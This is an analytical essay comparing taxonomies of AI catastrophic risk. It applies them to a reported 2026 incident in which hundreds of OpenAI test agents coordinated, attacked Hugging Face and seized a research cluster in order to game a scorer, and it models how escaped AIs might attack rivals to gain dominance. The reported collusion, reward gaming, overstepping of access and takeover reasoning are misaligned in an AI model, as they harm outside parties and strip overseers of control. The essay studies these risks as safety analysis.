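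Such a list helps people notice risks they have overlooked, but it can't show how much risk there is. Dai acknowledged that some entries are causes or special cases of others, so the 35 entries are not 35 separate chances of catastrophe. For example, poor global coordination leads to another entry, too little time for safety work. Dai suggested eventually turning the list into a graph showing how the entries are connected.

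*Classifying sources of AI x-risk* (Clarke, 2022) arranges the sources of existential risk ("x-risk") from AI in a tree with four branches. In the first, an AI with the wrong goals seeks power and permanently disempowers humanity. In the second, AI makes other sources of existential catastrophe worse. For instance, it might help a small group rule the world indefinitely or make it easier to create a dangerous pathogen.

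The third branch contains *risk factors*, which leave people less able to protect humanity's future but do not destroy it directly. If AI makes wars more frequent, countries may trust one another too little to cooperate against a later danger. If AI floods people with persuasive falsehoods, they may not agree that the danger exists. The last branch concerns conflict between powerful AI systems. To extract concessions, a system might threaten to create digital people and make them suffer.

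Misuse has no branch of its own in this tree. A would-be dictator belongs on the second branch and a political group that spreads propaganda belongs on the third, though both deliberately use AI to gain power. Clarke separates them by how directly the result would ruin humanity's future. The boundary is uncertain, because a war severe enough to cause extinction moves from the third branch to the second. When a reader called Mauricio proposed moving dangerous technologies to the risk factors, Clarke kept them where they were but agreed that the boundary was "fuzzy".

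### Krueger's objection

The AI researcher Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, argued that dividing existential risk into accidents and misuse does more harm than good. He thinks the large majority of this risk is structural, like climate change. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept a small risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. He expects that, without regulation, they will deploy AI recklessly.

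Krueger thinks neither word describes this behaviour. "Misuse" suggests a villain who gets the intended result, while "accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which excuses developers who should have known better. He objects to people presenting the two as the only choices, not to either word by itself.

Part of the dispute that followed was about the word "accident". One commenter pointed out that Americans call the Three Mile Island nuclear emergency an accident, though the official inquiry blamed plenty of people. Rohin Shah, who later led the DeepMind paper, wrote in the discussion of Krueger's post that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought it was "structural" that sounded like an excuse, because it implies that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. His concern is fair, since a company that wants to avoid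 blame has good reason to describe its own decisions as the result of market pressure.

Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone argue in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that structure is mainly a perspective one can take on any risk, including misuse and accidents. If so, it makes little sense to ask what share of existential risk is structural, or to claim that most of it is. They suggest asking instead how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other measures. Krueger could still make his main point by saying that better incentives would help more than better engineers for most paths to catastrophe, but he gives no estimate that would settle whether this is true.

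Defenders of the old categories also answered that the categories are still needed to explain the danger. One commenter reported that newcomers, even after many explanations, tend to assume that an AI could kill everyone only if somebody wanted it to, so they need a word for the case in which nobody did. Another considered a person who tries to use an AI to become dictator but fails to align it. This commenter counted the case as an accident, because what the owner wanted no longer matters once the AI is out of control.

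A stronger reason for keeping the categories is that they help identify who can act. A company can screen its users without waiting for its rivals to agree, but it can't end a race alone. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) add in *Misalignment or misuse?* that a remedy for one problem can worsen the other, arguing that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. An AI that reliably does what its user wants will do so for a terrorist too, unless something else stops it. They think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle, but a developer who treated misuse and misalignment as one structural problem might not notice the trade-off.

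### A rushed release

Suppose a developer has built an AI system to run electricity grids. In tests the system has twice ignored an order to stop, and the engineers want three more months to find out why. The managers know about the fault, but when they learn that a rival will release a similar product next week, they release theirs first. Some months later an operator orders the system to shut down a failing line. The system ignores the order, and several people die in the resulting blackout.

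This was an accident in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because the system behaved in a way nobody intended. It was not misuse, since no user wanted a blackout. But calling it only an accident leaves out the managers' decision, which is Krueger's complaint. A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post proposed using the finer scale found in law. Its levels are intent, knowledge that a side effect will happen, recklessness (knowing that it might happen), negligence (being unaware of a risk one should have known about) and accident, which nobody could have been expected to foresee. On this scale the managers were reckless.

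The cause was structural if the rival's product was equally undertested, because electricity companies would have bought that product instead, and waiting three months would mostly have changed whose system failed. If the rival had finished its tests, waiting would have removed most of the danger, and competition explains the managers' decision but does not excuse it. The managers may not have known which was true. A firm that cannot see its rival's test results can easily assume that the rival's product is undertested and that its own caution is therefore pointless.

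The other schemes classify the case differently. Shah and colleagues would call it misalignment if the system understood that it was defying the operator, and probably a mistake otherwise. They would treat the rush to release as a matter for governance, which they consider at least as important as the technical work but outside the scope of their paper. Bengio and colleagues would call the event a malfunction. Grey and Segerie would probably call it misalignment, amplified by the race and the managers' indifference. Dai's list has entries for too little time and for poor coordination. Clarke's tree covers existential catastrophes, so it has no obvious place for a single blackout.

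Krueger is right that "accident or misuse?" is a bad question about this release. Both answers leave out the rival and the fact that the managers knew about the fault. But the categories still help someone decide what to do, as long as more than one can apply. The engineers could repair the system, and the managers could have waited for the repair. A regulator could require both companies to pass the same tests, which would reduce the advantage of releasing early, but this remedy is the easiest to miss if one looks only at the final step.

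The number of developers changes how much each remedy can achieve. With no rival, the managers would have no competitive reason to hurry, but the fault would remain and their customers would have no other supplier. With five competing companies, one company's decision to wait would achieve less, because any of the other four might release an unsafe system first. Repairing the fault would still make that company's product safer, but only a rule or agreement covering all five would remove the pressure to skip the tests.

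## Classifying by the number and unity of the actors

One company that skips its safety tests is easier to stop and to blame than five that do. Critch and Russell (2023) therefore begin *TASRA*, their taxonomy of risks to whole societies, with whether any one group is answerable for the AI. Other researchers also classify risks by the number of actors, but some count humans, some count AI systems, and some count the agents in a causal chain. These counts can differ for a single event, as they do for the July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

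### Five questions about the creators

Critch and Russell borrow their method, *fault tree analysis*, from safety engineering. An engineer starts with a failure to avoid, such as a boiler explosion, and divides the ways it could happen by one condition after another. For example, the safety valve either worked or didn't, and in each case the pressure was either above the limit or not. If the answers at every split cover all the possibilities, the end points of the tree cover every way the boiler can explode.

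The tree in *TASRA* starts from the condition that AI technology has caused harm on the scale of a society. Five questions about the technology's creators lead to six types of harm:

1. *Is one unified group, such as a company, an army or a social movement, primarily accountable for creating it?* If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility. Critch and Russell's real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped about a trillion dollars off American shares within minutes.
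2. *Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society?* If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected". In one of their stories, a company generates artificial hate speech to train a filter, and the collection leaks.
3. *Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk?* If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected". An email assistant earns a reward whenever somebody sends the reply it suggests. It learns that anxious users accept more suggestions, and over some years it makes a large part of the population distrustful.
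4. *Did they intend to harm anyone?* If not, it is Type 4, wilful indifference. A company's automated testing finds that the business grows when users cause problems for one another, and the managers ignore the employees who object.
5. *Were they acting for a state?* If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponisation. If they were, it is Type 6, state weaponisation.

The tree makes the old division between accident and misuse only at its fourth question. Before that, it separates people who foresaw a danger from people who did not, which is the distinction Krueger found missing. The managers who released a faulty grid system to beat a rival would belong under Type 4 if the blackout was large enough to count as harm to a society.

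"Exhaustive" here means that every harm satisfying the starting condition falls into one of the six types, not that anyone has thought of every way AI could do harm. Critch and Russell concede that exhaustiveness is easy to achieve and may be worthless. Sorting disasters by whether they fall on a prime-numbered day of the month would also be exhaustive. They think a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions.

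Critch and Russell call Yampolskiy's matrix non-exhaustive because it assumes that a system's creators share one intention. If several systems with different objectives cause harm together, there may be no "creator's intent" to describe as malicious or mistaken. Type 1 covers these cases. They describe it as a hedge in case the other five types, which all depend on what the creators wanted or expected, miss something.

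This hedge makes Type 1 a mixed category. It includes both the flash crash and the "production web", a story in which automated companies slowly come to run an economy that no longer serves people. The two have little in common except that nobody in particular built what caused the harm. Critch and Russell's remedies for Type 1 are correspondingly broad. They want regulators to examine algorithms as they now examine food and drugs, and some institution to watch how computer systems interact worldwide, because individual companies might not notice the harm.

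The questions also concern creators, while many of the people who do harm with AI will be users. Under Type 5, Critch and Russell discuss a delivery drone that somebody converts to carry explosives. But whoever wrote the drone's software meant no harm, so the case could also fit Type 2, whose examples include the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype. Type 5 still fits if the attacker counts as the creator of a new weapon. The tree is exhaustive, so the converted drone must belong somewhere in it, but two careful readers may classify it differently.

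### Kinds of agent at each level of AI

Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* covers only catastrophes that would kill everyone or end civilisation. It arranges them in a grid whose rows are levels of AI, from *narrow* AI, which is skilled in one domain, through *young* AI, which is slightly more capable than a human, to *mature* AI, which has taken over the Earth or spread beyond it.

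The columns classify catastrophes by the kind of agency behind them. Humans may make an error, want destruction, or risk everyone's safety for profit. The AI may have a bug, pursue goals that conflict with human ones, misinterpret the goals people gave it, or obey a malevolent owner. Another column covers interaction among many agents, and the last columns cover catastrophes with no agency behind them, including one that happens because nobody built the AI that could have prevented it.

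Turchin and Denkenberger chose these axes because the level of AI roughly indicates how much time remains to prepare, and the kind of agency shows whom to watch or restrain. In their grid, a mistaken order to an army of robots is a human error at the level of narrow AI. An AI that engineers a disaster to escape its makers' control belongs further down, in a column for the AI's own goals.

Above the narrow AI level, the three columns for human agency are empty, and people appear only as malevolent owners. Each cell holds one typical example, so an empty cell does not necessarily mean there is no risk. Still, the pattern fits Turchin and Denkenberger's baseline, in which one AI begins to improve itself, outpaces all others and becomes a singleton. If several AIs stayed at roughly the same level, human mistakes and malice could matter for much longer. The grid accommodates this possibility awkwardly,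 by placing a cold war between two AIs in the row for a singleton.

Placing a catastrophe in a column also requires identifying its main cause. Turchin and Denkenberger accept that accidents usually combine failures at several levels, but think most have one main contributor, where prevention should concentrate. Their example is the 2018 Uber crash, from which they conclude that the car needed to get better at recognising pedestrians. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe attribute the crash to the disabled emergency brake, and on their account improving pedestrian recognition would have fixed the wrong part.

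### One or many humans, one or many AIs

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) treats the use of AI as delegation, in which people hand a task to a machine, and classifies it by the number of humans and the number of AI systems. Each label gives the number of humans first. One person with one assistant is *single/single* delegation. A person directing a team of AI agents is *single/multi*, an assistant that serves a whole office is *multi/single*, and a stock market full of competing trading programs is *multi/multi*.

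Most technical safety research up to then had concerned the single/single case. Critch and Krueger doubted that this case would last once a single AI became powerful. Outsiders would want a share of control, and the creators might disagree about how to use the system. The creators would also have good reason to sell copies, and competitors to build their own. This argument is about the number of people and systems involved, which can grow without adding centres of power. For example, a thousand customers may rent AIs from one company that can still switch off every AI.

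Counting the humans and AI systems involved requires first deciding what to treat as one. Critch and Krueger count an institution as a single human if it is organised well enough for an AI system to treat it as one, but they leave open how to tell whether it is. They also say it may be useful to view the same group of AIs both as several systems and as one composite system.

The same work contains an earlier version of the *TASRA* tree, limited to AI that could cause human extinction and that nobody could stop once it was in use. Like the later tree, it first divides cases by whether a single team was responsible. Critch and Krueger imagine one group running a powerful system that lacks some crucial ability, while a second group publishes an algorithm that supplies it. The system finds the algorithm and becomes unstoppable, though neither group built an unstoppable system.

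A later branch covers *involuntary* deployment, where developers know that a system is dangerous and try to contain it, but it gets out. Somebody may release it by accident or steal it, or a running copy may acquire the goal of escaping and succeed. *TASRA* has no separate type for this.

### Chin's seven dimensions

Chin describes each risk along seven dimensions instead of assigning it to a single category. *Intent* and *entity* resemble two of the MIT database's variables. *Competency* is whether an AI causes harm by succeeding at something people don't want or by failing at something they do want. *Linearity* is whether the harm follows a simple chain or depends on feedback and cascades. *Reach* distinguishes harm to the people involved from harm to outsiders, and *order* distinguishes direct effects from their consequences, such as political unrest after mass unemployment.

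The remaining dimension is *polarity*. Chin assigns a value to each of six catastrophic risks:

| Risk | Polarity |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Single-agent |
| Cyberattacks | Single-agent |
| Sudden loss of control | Single-agent |
| Gradual loss of control | Multi-agent |
| Environmental damage | Variable |
| Geopolitical conflict | Variable |

These values count the agents in the causal chain, not the world's centres of power. Geopolitical conflict can therefore be "variable" even though it needs at least two rival powers. Similarly, a gradual loss of control could be a multi-agent risk even under a world government, if thousands of separate systems took over people's work and nobody could trace the result to any one of them.

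Chin suggests extra measures for multi-agent risks, such as mapping how agents interact and analysing possible attacks on or by groups of agents. He suggests none for single-agent risks beyond those listed under the other dimensions. An analyst who accepted the table might therefore consider each agent separately when preparing for cyberattacks.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each a separately running copy of a model, and meant each to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account of what followed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

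About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models and data. No human had told them to do this. Because of a flaw in the test, many had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

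According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. In a summary of the joint investigation, Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) attributed roughly 5 percent of it to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

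The numbers are estimates. METR relied on data that OpenAI supplied, and there was so much of it that the team had AI agents do much of the analysis, though it describes these agents as often unreliable.

All six schemes in the table predate the incident, so classifying it means applying their definitions. The third column shows which parts of each classification follow from the definition and which require judgement.

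| Scheme | Placement | Settled or judged | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | External cause, by mistake, before deployment | "External" is settled, since the agents did not rewrite themselves; the rest is judgement | Better design and training before release |
| Slattery and colleagues (MIT) | AI entity, intentional, before deployment | Entity and intent are settled; timing is judgement | Technical standards for AI systems |
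| Hendrycks and colleagues (Center for AI Safety) | Rogue AI and organisational risk | Judgement | Research on controlling AI; audits and information security |
| Shah and colleagues (DeepMind) | Misalignment | Settled for agents that recognised the attack as outside their task; judgement for the others | Better supervision in training; treating the AI like an untrusted employee |
| Critch and Russell (*TASRA*) | Type 2, bigger than expected | Judgement; the harm may be too small for the tree | Limits on how much an AI can affect |
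| Chin | Competent, AI entity, multi-agent, with harm to outsiders | "Multi-agent" is judgement; the rest is fairly clear | Mapping interactions among agents |

The case's placement in *TASRA* is the least certain. One company created the agents, so the case is not Type 1. The main model was for internal research, which suggests that OpenAI didn't expect it to affect society and would make the case Type 2. But OpenAI runs such tests because its models might be dangerous. If "the technology" means the company's whole line of models, then the creators expected both a major impact and a substantial risk, which makes the case Type 4. That type's name, "wilful indifference", seems wrong for a company that was looking for the danger when it happened. Critch and Krueger's category of involuntary deployment describes the case better, though they reserved it for systems that could end humanity.

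The schemes also differ on whether the fault lay with the AI or with the people running it. The MIT and DeepMind definitions place it with the AI, because the agents knew what they were doing. Yampolskiy's places it with the designers. The case fits two of the sources in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme about equally well, because the agents were proxy gaming when they tried to get a passing score without solving the task, and the organisation missed warnings.

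Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI failed to act on. According to OpenAI, one team noticed message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what it meant.

These disagreements matter less for choosing a remedy because OpenAI is trying most of the remedies together. It is training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. It is also isolating its tests more strictly, monitoring the models' reasoning, and setting clearer rules about who can halt a run.

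The evidence suggests that containment would have been enough to prevent this attack. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems in the same test when they ran with the instructions and software used in its public product. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both figures are the company's own, and it produced them after it knew what to look for. Containment also would not have changed how the model tends to behave without it, which would matter if somebody stole the model.

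### One developer and 700 agents

The number of actors in the attack on Hugging Face depends on what is counted. There was one developer and, on the evidence so far, two models, but about 700 agents. Critch and Russell first ask about creators, so they would count one. Chin's polarity is based on agents, which makes the answer many, even though Chin classes cyberattacks in general as single-agent.

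The agents' behavior fell somewhere between that of one mind and that of 700 independent decision-makers. OpenAI writes that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence". Agents interfered with one another's work, and a few refused to take part or tried to stop the transfer of private data. But agents also influenced one another's decisions. METR estimates that a single agent issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Another agent had doubts about attacking a real company, but dropped them when a different agent posted "GO" and a deadline.

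About 58 percent of the agents that used the board joined the attack, and METR found that at its height the vast majority of those using the board were taking part. Of all the agents OpenAI launched, at most a few percent joined, but this is not evidence of restraint, because most agents never found the board. A test of one isolated agent would have missed this group behavior and underestimated what the agents could do, since together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

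Critch and Russell anticipated part of the problem with a much milder example. If a chatbot persuades one person to spend a lunch break in Central Park, that person has a pleasant walk, but if a million copies each persuade someone to go, the park is too crowded for anyone to enjoy. They conclude that an AI should behave differently, and usually more cautiously, depending on how many copies of it are running. Many of the Hugging Face agents did the opposite, attempting more because they had found other copies.

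In *ARCHES*'s terms, this was single/multi delegation, with one company directing many AIs. Even "single" is doubtful, because the people who saw the warning in May and the people who needed it in July did not share what they knew. But OpenAI was one actor when it came to stopping the agents, since it didn't need anyone else's consent to begin shutting down the test runs on 19 July.

Suppose instead that half of the 700 agents had belonged to a rival laboratory, and that the two sets of agents had met on a service both companies used. They could have done the same things to Hugging Face. Little would change in Chin's terms, since the attack would still be multi-agent. But no single group would be accountable for all the agents, so the case would arguably move to Type 1, and OpenAI could have switched off only its own half.

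## What decides whether one AI or many become dominant

OpenAI could stop its agents because it controlled the computers they ran on. If several very capable AIs escape human control, each may try to disable the others, and the outcome could depend on which one is ready first. In their 2023 draft, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this contest to estimate how likely it is to leave a single winner. They assume each AI seeks power and can plan how to get it.

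### The lag-attack-defence model

The model uses four lengths of time:

- *Takeoff time* runs from the moment an AI comes into existence until it is pursuing its goals on its own and is able to plan an attack or a defence.
- *Lag time* is the delay between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- *Attack time* is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack, meaning any action that permanently disempowers a rival whose defence isn't ready.
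- *Defence time* is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and complete a defence.

Suppose takeoff takes 100 days for both AIs, and the second begins 15 days after the first. An attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 12. The first AI finishes its takeoff on day 100 and can complete an attack on day 130. The second finishes its takeoff on day 115 and its defence on day 127, so both survive. If the second had begun a week later, it would not have finished its defence until day 134, and the attack would have left one dominant AI.

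In general, one AI dominates exactly when

takeoff time + attack time < lag time + takeoff time + defence time.

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it cancels, leaving attack time < lag time + defence time. The second AI therefore has to prepare its defence faster than the first prepares its attack, by enough to make up for starting late.

Bostrom argued that the course of takeoff matters. Two projects might each need a year to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, with one six months ahead. If the first nine months are slow and the last three are fast, the leader finishes three months before its rival reaches the fast stage. In the model this doesn't help the leader, because a completed defence always holds, however capable the attacker is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the course of takeoff would matter if greater capability improved the attacker's odds. Takeoff time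 also cancels out only if it is the same for both AIs. If the second needed ten extra days, perhaps because its developers had taken more care over its goals, that would have the same effect as ten more days of lag.

The simplest version of the model rests on eight assumptions:

1. The first AI can attack but not defend, and the second can defend but not attack.
2. Each of them acts as soon as it can.
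3. Both know which of them is first.
4. There are only two AIs.
5. An attack succeeds if the target's defence is incomplete, and otherwise fails.
6. There is only one round of conflict.
7. Neither AI knows what the other has decided to do.
8. They can't avoid the conflict by bargaining.

### From times to probabilities

Nobody knows what these times will be, so the draft offers two ways to work with guesses. The simpler one only ranks the lag, attack time and defence time from longest to shortest. If either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time, the first AI wins. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, a forecaster expects the lag to last months, an attack to take days, and a defence to take about half as long as an attack.

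| Order, longest first | Example probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | One AI dominates |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | One AI dominates |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | One AI dominates |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | One AI dominates |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |

The first four rows add up to 0.92, which is a lower bound because the first AI can also win in the last two rows. For example, if an attack takes ten days, the lag is six days and a defence takes five, the first AI still wins because the attack takes less time than the lag and the defence combined, even though it is the longest of the three.

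The second method gives each time a probability distribution. In this example, the times are independent and normally distributed, with the earlier averages of 15 days for the lag, 30 for an attack and 12 for a defence, and a standard deviation of 3 days each. Lag plus defence minus attack then averages 15 + 12 − 30 = −3 days, with a standard deviation of √(9 + 9 + 9), or about 5.2 days. The first AI wins when this total is positive, which happens about 28 percent of the time.

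The answer is very sensitive to the inputs. In one of the draft's examples, the lag and attack times are the same, but a defence takes about 3 days, and the chance that one AI dominates is only 0.3 percent. If a defence took 18 days, it would be about 72 percent. A forecaster much less sure of the original averages, with a standard deviation of 10 days for each, would get 43 percent. The model is therefore more useful for identifying which times matter than for predicting the outcome.

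Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards expecting attacks to be quicker than defences. They draw on research on cybersecurity, where an attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed. The advantage may pass to the defender once it has the resources to find nearly all the flaws, but each repair also has to reach every machine. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to develop. This supports the worry that attacks will be quicker than defences, but taking over a browser is far easier than permanently disabling another AI, so we can't infer from it how long a decisive attack would take.

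### When the AIs can choose

An AI that can win may still decide not to attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein next assume that each AI maximises expected utility, which means weighting the value of each outcome by its probability. If *p* is the chance of success, the first AI attacks when

*p* × value of victory + (1 − *p*) × value of a failed attack > value of not attacking.

If an AI values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 60, and a failed attack at 50, it will attack when its chance of success is above 20 percent. If retaliation would reduce the value of a failed attack to zero, the AI will attack only when that chance is above 60 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think victory would usually be worth far more than peace, so they expect an attack unless failure would leave the AI much worse off. An attack would be less likely from an AI that cared little about the distant future,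 since a rival might not get in its way for years.

If both AIs can choose between attack and defence, the first AI would still usually attack, because in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's ranking a failed attack is about as good for it as a successful defence. Either way, it survives and has a hostile rival. That ranking would be wrong if the rival could retaliate severely. The second AI can win by attacking only if the lag plus its attack time is shorter than the first AI's defence time, and it has no defence while it prepares the attack.

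An AI's uncertainty about whether it is first has a larger effect. Its attack may come too late, and someone else may be about to strike. Both possibilities make defence more attractive.

Adding more AIs also makes a single winner less likely, because the first AI must beat every rival before that rival's defence is ready. If it had a 28 percent chance against each of three rivals, and the results were independent, it would have about a 2 percent chance of beating all three. The results probably wouldn't be independent, because a fast attacker is fast against everyone and rivals built from the same software may share a flaw. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore think that having AIs with different weaknesses would give some protection, but they note that this variety could make it harder to align all of them by one method.

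### Bargaining, theft and human intervention

The assumption that the AIs can't bargain is open to doubt, because conflict usually causes both sides losses that a deal could avoid. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend it with two conditions from the political scientist James Fearon. Rational opponents may fight if they have private information and reason to lie about it, or if they can't trust each other to keep a deal. Here the second AI would gain little by making concessions, since the first would still benefit from attacking afterwards. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that both problems are especially likely between AIs and people, partly because people find it hard to measure what an AI can do or interpret how it works. Two AIs might understand each other better, and if they had much to gain from trade, the first might prefer to keep its word.

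A policy can have opposite effects depending on whether the AIs can bargain. In the draft, concealing each AI's strength from the other makes conflict less likely because attacking becomes riskier. If the AIs could bargain, the same secrecy might cause a conflict by preventing them from agreeing on what deal is fair.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein justify considering a single round of conflict by arguing that the first clash probably decides the outcome. But a defence that works this year may not work against next year's attack. If one AI had a 5 percent chance of winning outright in each of ten rounds, the chance that the world would still be multipolar after all ten would be only about 60 percent. Repeated contact could also discourage attacks, since the others could punish an aggressor by refusing to trade with it.

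Theft could shorten the lag. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said that security experts at major AI companies had told him the Chinese Communist Party had probably penetrated their companies already. This claim is second-hand, and access to a company's network doesn't necessarily mean access to its best model. A stolen copy would also have a disadvantage as a rival, because the original AI would know its weaknesses.

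People could also intervene by refusing to build such AIs or by finding a way to detect and disable them. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* considers what nuclear powers might do. If one of them secretly approached a decisive lead and the others found out, they might threaten or sabotage the project until its owner agreed to share control. The leader might also buy time with token concessions. The essay notes that foreign inspections of the secret Soviet biological weapons programme began two years after a defector exposed it. Intervention at that pace would come too late if attack times were measured in days. The essay gives a two-thirds chance that the leading project tries for dominance, but this is one person's rough estimate.

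### Can gradual progress produce one winner?

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project might get far enough ahead to dominate even if AI improves gradually and many developers share the advances. He adopted the AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Under that assumption, he put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 percent or more.

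His argument starts from military history. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought that the Germany of 1939 would probably have defeated the whole world of 1910. A country with a 30-year lead over all others could therefore have conquered them. If progress were 10 times faster, a three-year lead might be enough, and if it were 100 times faster, a lead of about four months might be. Leads of this size are fairly common in technology.

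The leading project could stay ahead without out-inventing everyone else combined, because it could use the discoveries others publish while keeping its own secret. Kokotajlo expected spying to speed up much less than research, because people would still be running the companies. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. He answered the objection that rivals could pool their research by saying that a successful coalition would itself be a single project.

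A few months later, Kokotajlo found a mistake in his argument. As he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he had confused a lead in discoveries with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 30 secret discoveries and its rivals make ten a year. The rivals need three years to catch up. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, they need less than four months. Faster progress shortens the lead needed for domination, but it also shortens the lead that the leader has.

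Kokotajlo compares AI projects to two cars accelerating on a slip road, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap stays at three seconds. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the gap in seconds shrinks. The wind represents public research, so a project can keep its lead in time only if it makes a large share of the world's progress itself and keeps that progress secret. He thought 30 percent of the strategically relevant research would probably be enough if one company had that share at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

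He withdrew the original argument but still considered the outcome possible. Someone asked him whether military advantage depends on the number of secret discoveries rather than the time needed to match them, and he conceded that it might. In that case, the growing gap in discoveries matters more than the time lag. He also pointed out that a company could take over a government from within, for example through AI-assisted lobbying, without having to defeat it in war.

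### How far apart developers are now

The leading developers are close in capability by the available measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into one score. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 held first place for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median time in first place was about seven weeks.

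The table gives some of the highest scores from an edition of Epoch's data that runs to mid-June 2026.

| Developer | Country | Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 155.1 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 154.6 |
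| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.2 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.7 |

Alibaba's model scored about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, which suggests that the best Chinese model was around six months behind. The scores are imprecise enough that the uncertainty ranges for Alibaba's and OpenAI's models overlap.

The lag of *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, also matters because it limits how long a capability stays with a few companies. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that this lag had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on the index. It compared those 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so the difference may be larger than "four months" suggests. In October 2025 Epoch AI had put the average lag at about three months. Its later estimates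 for particular skills are longer, at about seven months for visual reasoning and six to seven for cyber capabilities. If AIs would attack one another mainly through software, the cyber figure is more relevant to the lag-attack-defence model than the overall average.

These comparisons mostly cover released models. Epoch's table lists an unreleased Google DeepMind system for mathematics, but gives it no score. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was also unreleased. The true gap could be larger than the public one if the leader is withholding its best systems, or smaller if its rivals are withholding theirs. In Kokotajlo's 2019 scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" at about the time their AI begins to speed up research.

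### How a small lead could grow

One developer might be four months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to make its research ten times faster. Before its rival reached the same point, the leader would make as much progress as it would have made in 40 months at the old speed. If the rival then followed the same path, it would still be only four months behind, but the leader would be able to do far more. This is Kokotajlo's pair of cars without the wind, since the extra speed comes from an AI that only the leader has.

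The same lead can also become more dangerous if attack and defence get faster. In one of the draft's examples, an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the second AI is 51 days behind, so the first AI wins by one day. If faster AIs halve both times, the first AI wins by 26 days. If scarce resources make both take 50% longer, the second AI completes its defence with 24 days to spare. A seven-week lead means little if a decisive attack takes two years to prepare, but it would be enough to win if the attack took a month.

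*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* gives reasons to doubt that one developer would pull so far ahead. Additional intelligence may bring diminishing returns, and hardware has physical limits that software can't remove. If a chip shortage limited the leader's research to one and a half times its normal speed, the leader would make six months' worth of ordinary progress during a four-month head start, and a rival might well remain competitive. We can't predict from current scores on Epoch's index whether a leader would pull further ahead than that, because the scores measure what finished models can do, not how much those models will speed up their own developer's research.

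## Misaligned goals in one AI and in many

An AI that pulls far ahead of its rivals is much more dangerous if it has goals its developers did not intend. In an *AI takeover*, AI systems with goals people would not endorse come to make the most consequential decisions. The systems might seize this power, or people might gradually hand it to them. The number of comparable AI systems matters more than the number of developers or states, because one dominant AI could take over alone, while an AI with many equals would need the others to join in, or at least not to stop it.

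### Seven takeover scenarios

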